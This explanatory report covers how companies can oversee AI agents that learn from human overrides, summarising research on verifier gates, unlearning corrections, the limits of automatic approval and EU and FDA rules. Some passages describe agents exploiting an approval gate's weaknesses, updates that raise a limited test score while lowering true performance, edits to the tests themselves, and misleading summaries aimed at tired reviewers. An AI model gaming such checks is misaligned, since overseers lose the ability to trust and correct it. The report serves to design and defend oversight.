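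This process is close to the one for the contracts folder. Its checks can't guarantee that a rule is correct before a person approves it, although the paper says they do. If a rule wrongly catches one case in 100, a sample of 50 cases has a 61% chance of containing none of those errors. Preferring narrow rules can also leave mistakes uncaught. A rule about young contracts that was written after one stop would match 44 other folders from last month. Unless somebody recognised those as the same mistake, the system might narrow the rule until it protected only the first folder.

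The agent itself does not learn from these corrections, so it keeps making the same choice and the layer has to correct it each time. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues plan to move frequent corrections into the agent eventually. Their evidence so far is a working invoice-processing program and a set of software tests, and they report no figures on how much the corrections improve the program's decisions.

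*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) deals with a different power, the power to declare a job finished. Its agents can only claim to have finished. A separate verifier, which can read the work but not change it, accepts the claim if 11 conditions hold, including that the evidence is good enough and that somebody is responsible for the task. If anything is unclear, the verifier withholds acceptance. If the verifier quietly repaired bad work, it would be checking its own repairs, and nobody could tell from the log who had done what.

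This system learns outside live operation. Past reviews and rule violations produce suggested changes, and a person has to approve each one before agents can reuse it. With this design, no override could change the storage company's agent while it was working.

Of the 1,800 checks with a known outcome, 1,791 ended in acceptance. But nearly all of the 1,800 came from tests, drills and similar sources, and only 17 came from real work. The verifier accepted nine of those 17 and blocked eight. Nguyen and Tran say the figures don't measure reliability. They also tried an automatic adviser, but gave it no authority because it was right about only two of the 518 cases it flagged as risky.

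| Design | What the agent may do | What people decide | What the evaluation did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Authority Injection | Read standing orders | Which orders to give and when to cancel them | Free-text orders, or attempts to tamper |
| Agent Gym | Its usual work, which a separate layer corrects | Which corrections become rules | Whether decisions improve |
| Verify-gated runtime | Claim that a job is finished | Which lessons agents may reuse | Whether the lessons help, going back after a real failure, or the same agents without the verifier |

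These evaluations show that engineers can build controls over how an agent learns from overrides. None of them shows that an agent got better because people controlled its learning this way, which is harder to demonstrate.

### Taking one person's corrections back out

Rolling back the agent is simple when the company wants to undo everything since version 13, but harder when only some of the lessons were bad. Suppose an overseer misunderstood the retention rules for six months, and 30 other people corrected the agent during that time. Going back six months would also discard those 30 people's corrections.

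In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied this problem with two simulated robots, one that delivers objects through gaps in a wall and an arm that puts things on a shelf. Three programs played users with different preferences and took turns correcting the robot, which retrained after each turn. The researchers then tried to remove one user's influence, aiming for the robot that would have existed if that user had never taken part. They could compute this target by rerunning the history without the user. A real company couldn't do that, because it can't ask everyone else to repeat months of corrections.

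The result depends on how people correct the robot. When users took over completely, the researchers could remove one user's data by going back to the point before that user's first session and repeating everyone else's sessions in the original order. This brought the robot as close to the target as random variation in training allows. Deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest all at once did not work, mainly because the latest sessions had originally had the most effect, and a single mixed training run loses that order. Repeating the right sessions in a shuffled order also moved the result away from the target.

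When users only nudged the robot, no method reached the target. A nudge mixes the robot's own action with the one the user wanted:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{user}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the nudge. Suppose a robot would normally steer straight ahead (0), and Ann teaches it to steer fully right (1). Ben wants it to steer fully left (−1) and nudges with a strength of 0.3. The recorded correction is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$, which still points right. Without Ann it would have been $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-1) = -0.3$. If the company now deletes all of Ann's data, Ben's correction of 0.4 stays in the record and goes on teaching the robot to steer right.

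Recomputing Ben's corrections as though Ann had never been there fixed only part of the problem when Pathak and Krishna tried it, even though they knew exactly what each user wanted. Ann had also changed where the robot went, and so which situations Ben saw. The log doesn't contain the corrections Ben would have made in situations he never saw.

Editing a storage agent's work resembles a nudge, while halting a deletion and archiving the folder is more like a takeover. If the overseer changes three lines of a 40-line clearance plan, the company saves a corrected plan in which the agent wrote the other 37 lines, and everyone who corrected the agent earlier helped shape those lines. This gives the company a reason to store the agent's draft and the person's change separately, though the experiment suggests that won't be enough.

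A company might instead stop accepting corrections from the bad overseer and let the others correct the robot. That worked for habits that every other overseer noticed and corrected. But the robot's preference for a certain gap levelled off at about 15% of its original strength, because its stored training data still included the removed overseer's old corrections. After the researchers deleted those corrections, the preference fell to about 2%.

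The log was less useful for finding out who had taught the robot something. It was enough to identify a single clearly harmful user among three in 85% to 95% of runs. With six ordinary users, though, removing each one in turn ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because these were small simulated robots with perfectly consistent users, and the effects were small compared with the random variation in training. But nudges carry earlier influence for a simple arithmetic reason, which should apply much more widely.

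Written rules are easier to remove, but later changes can depend on them too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking each accepted change to its source, the evidence for it, whoever checked it, and everything that later depends on it. After removing a bad change, people should retest whatever depended on it and keep watching in case the problem returns. For example, if the storage company withdraws its ten-year rule, it should also review any rule that somebody wrote because contracts had started to fill a drive.

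### What an automatic gate can't guarantee

Letting a program approve changes would save people time, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can, in general, always give an answer while accepting every improvement and nothing else.

Suppose there is such a gate, $V$, where $V(p,q) = 1$ means that it accepts replacing agent $p$ with agent $q$. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain test, and 0 otherwise. The present agent, $p$, scores 0. Now somebody writes a new agent, $q$, which contains a copy of the gate, runs it on its own code, and then does the opposite of what the gate's answer would justify:

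$$\text{output of } q = 1 - V(p,q)$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result about self-referring programs, guarantees that such a $q$ exists.

Three workarounds fail. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because a program could try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code makes $q$ harder to write, but $q$ still exists. A gate that only has to find one improvement when the proposals include one fails in the same way.

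A gate that rejects every change meets half of the requirement, because it never accepts a bad one. A more useful gate accepts only changes that are mathematically proven to be improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it will reject infinitely many real improvements.

The proof concerns the worst case, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that its first version is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classical result. Few updates to a storage agent will contain a copy of the company's approval software. But an agent that has learned what the gate tends to accept could exploit the gate's weaknesses without one. The company can make that harder by limiting the changes an agent can propose or what it can learn about the gate. It can also choose a gate that never accepts a bad change, if it is willing to lose some good ones.

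The company can get a weaker guarantee. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and scores each agent only on what it achieves within a fixed number of steps, $T$. The gate can then run each proposal for $T$ steps and pick one that scores higher than the present agent. If any proposal is an improvement by this measure, the gate will find one, and it will never accept a change that isn't. The trick with $q$ fails because simulating every proposal for up to $T$ steps takes more than $T$ steps in total, so an agent that ran the gate inside itself would run out of time and score 0.

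The guarantee covers only the limited score. Moser and colleagues give a series of updates that each raise this score and lower the true one. For example, an agent could complete ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes one task fast enough and breaks another, which raises the limited score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. Each update passed the gate because it raised the limited score, and nobody tried to trick the gate.

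If the storage company judges each version by the complaints that arrive within 30 days, it can approve a year of updates that make the agent better at handling photos but worse at handling contracts that nobody will look for until a lawsuit. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally checking with a longer time limit, which for the company means reviewing deletions from a year ago.

The proof doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program of the kind it describes. Human judgement could therefore still help, though this isn't evidence that people judge well.

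### The load on the people who approve

Many overrides have the same cause, so the person who diagnoses them may be able to group them into fewer proposals. If each of the 200 monthly overrides led to its own proposal, and a careful review took half an hour, approval would take 100 hours a month. With 12 grouped proposals, it would take six hours, and the approver would see all the contracts cases together.

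*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study, shows what happens when developers approve actions one at a time, without such grouping. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, people had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a person who approves a short command to run a script also approves whatever is inside the script. For a proposed rule, the replay's list of affected folders gives reviewers the information those requests lacked.

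Longer records don't solve this by themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up on logs and reasoning traces because they were short of time, tired or had too much to read, although they still wanted a lasting record. The study also suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a deadline. If so, a system that treats a month of approvals as a record of what people want would partly be learning how busy they were.

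Companies are therefore moving towards asking for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers, and both Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a central weakness. Companies can sort proposed changes by the same principle. A rule that makes the storage agent delete less can have a quick review, since its worst result is a full drive. A rule that lets the agent delete more, or ask less, needs a full review. The sorting must not depend on the agent's description of the change because, as the same document reports, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to use harmless-looking summaries to get past tired reviewers.

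The company can also measure whether approvers actually review proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and planting wrong proposals that software blocks before they can do damage. If approval is a formality, the agent has more freedom in practice than the company's policy gives it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also checking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise.

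With 12 real proposals a month, the company could add a planted one each month, such as a rule that quietly exempts the legal drive from approval. An approver who catches nine bad proposals in ten has an 89% chance of catching at least ten of the 12 planted in a year, while one who catches half has a 2% chance. This test clearly distinguishes the two approvers, but it takes a year, and a company that approves fewer changes will have to wait longer or review old decisions instead.

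### Changes to the tests themselves

The proposals so far would change how the agent treats folders. Others would affect how people judge proposals, by changing which past jobs go into the replay, how long the log is kept, or who may approve. Suppose an update removes contracts from the replay set, and the new version passes as a result. The approval is then worthless, even though every step of the process worked as designed.

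Gong and colleagues propose a stricter condition for these changes, which is that approval must stay with an authority the proposed update can't modify or replace. The storage company could let the legal department approve rules about contracts, but require its internal auditors to approve any change to the replay set or the list of approvers. The company would keep the auditors' list on a system the agent can't reach. The auditors should also run the old tests on each version that passes the new ones, so that the company doesn't mistake an easier test for a better agent.

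A second approver helps only if they can notice things the first would miss. Gong and colleagues warn that separate checkers may miss the same problems, which is especially likely if both are language models with similar training. This can also happen when two people rely on the same summary by the agent.

Under this arrangement, changes to the auditors' authority also need approval. At some point, that approval has to come from people or institutions outside the process, such as the company's directors or a regulator.

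### What European and American law require

The EU's AI Act has rules for this, but they don't apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and justice, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

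Three provisions of the Act as adopted in 2024 are relevant to learning from overrides. Article 14 requires that people be able to override or stop a system, understand its limits, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article concerns the system in use, so it doesn't settle who approves what the system learns.

Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a feedback loop can arise when an agent handles contracts at night and then learns from the night overseer's silence. The Act lets developers choose the remedy.

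A high-risk system has to pass an assessment before it goes on the market, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Congress gave it the power in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

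- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. The maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might get permission to retrain it for new scanners, as long as the retrained version still finds a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover using the software for a different disease.

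Both laws thus let an authority approve a whole class of changes in advance, with limits, but they differ in who judges those limits. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan itself. Under the AI Act, providers do the assessment themselves for most of the uses in Annex III, so the company that wants the changes often also decides whether its own description of them is good enough. Neither law requires a person to approve every update. An FDA plan can include changes that the software makes automatically, in which case the testing protocol takes the place of a human approver and has all the limits of an automatic gate.

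Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Act suits agents. The Act is written for systems that have clear boundaries when they go on the market and fairly stable risks afterwards, which doesn't fit an agent that learns from its overseers. They also point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The storage agent probably isn't high-risk, and it isn't a medical device, so the company would have to adopt a process like the one for the contracts folder voluntarily. If the company used the same agent to sort job applications, the high-risk rules would apply, because recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III.
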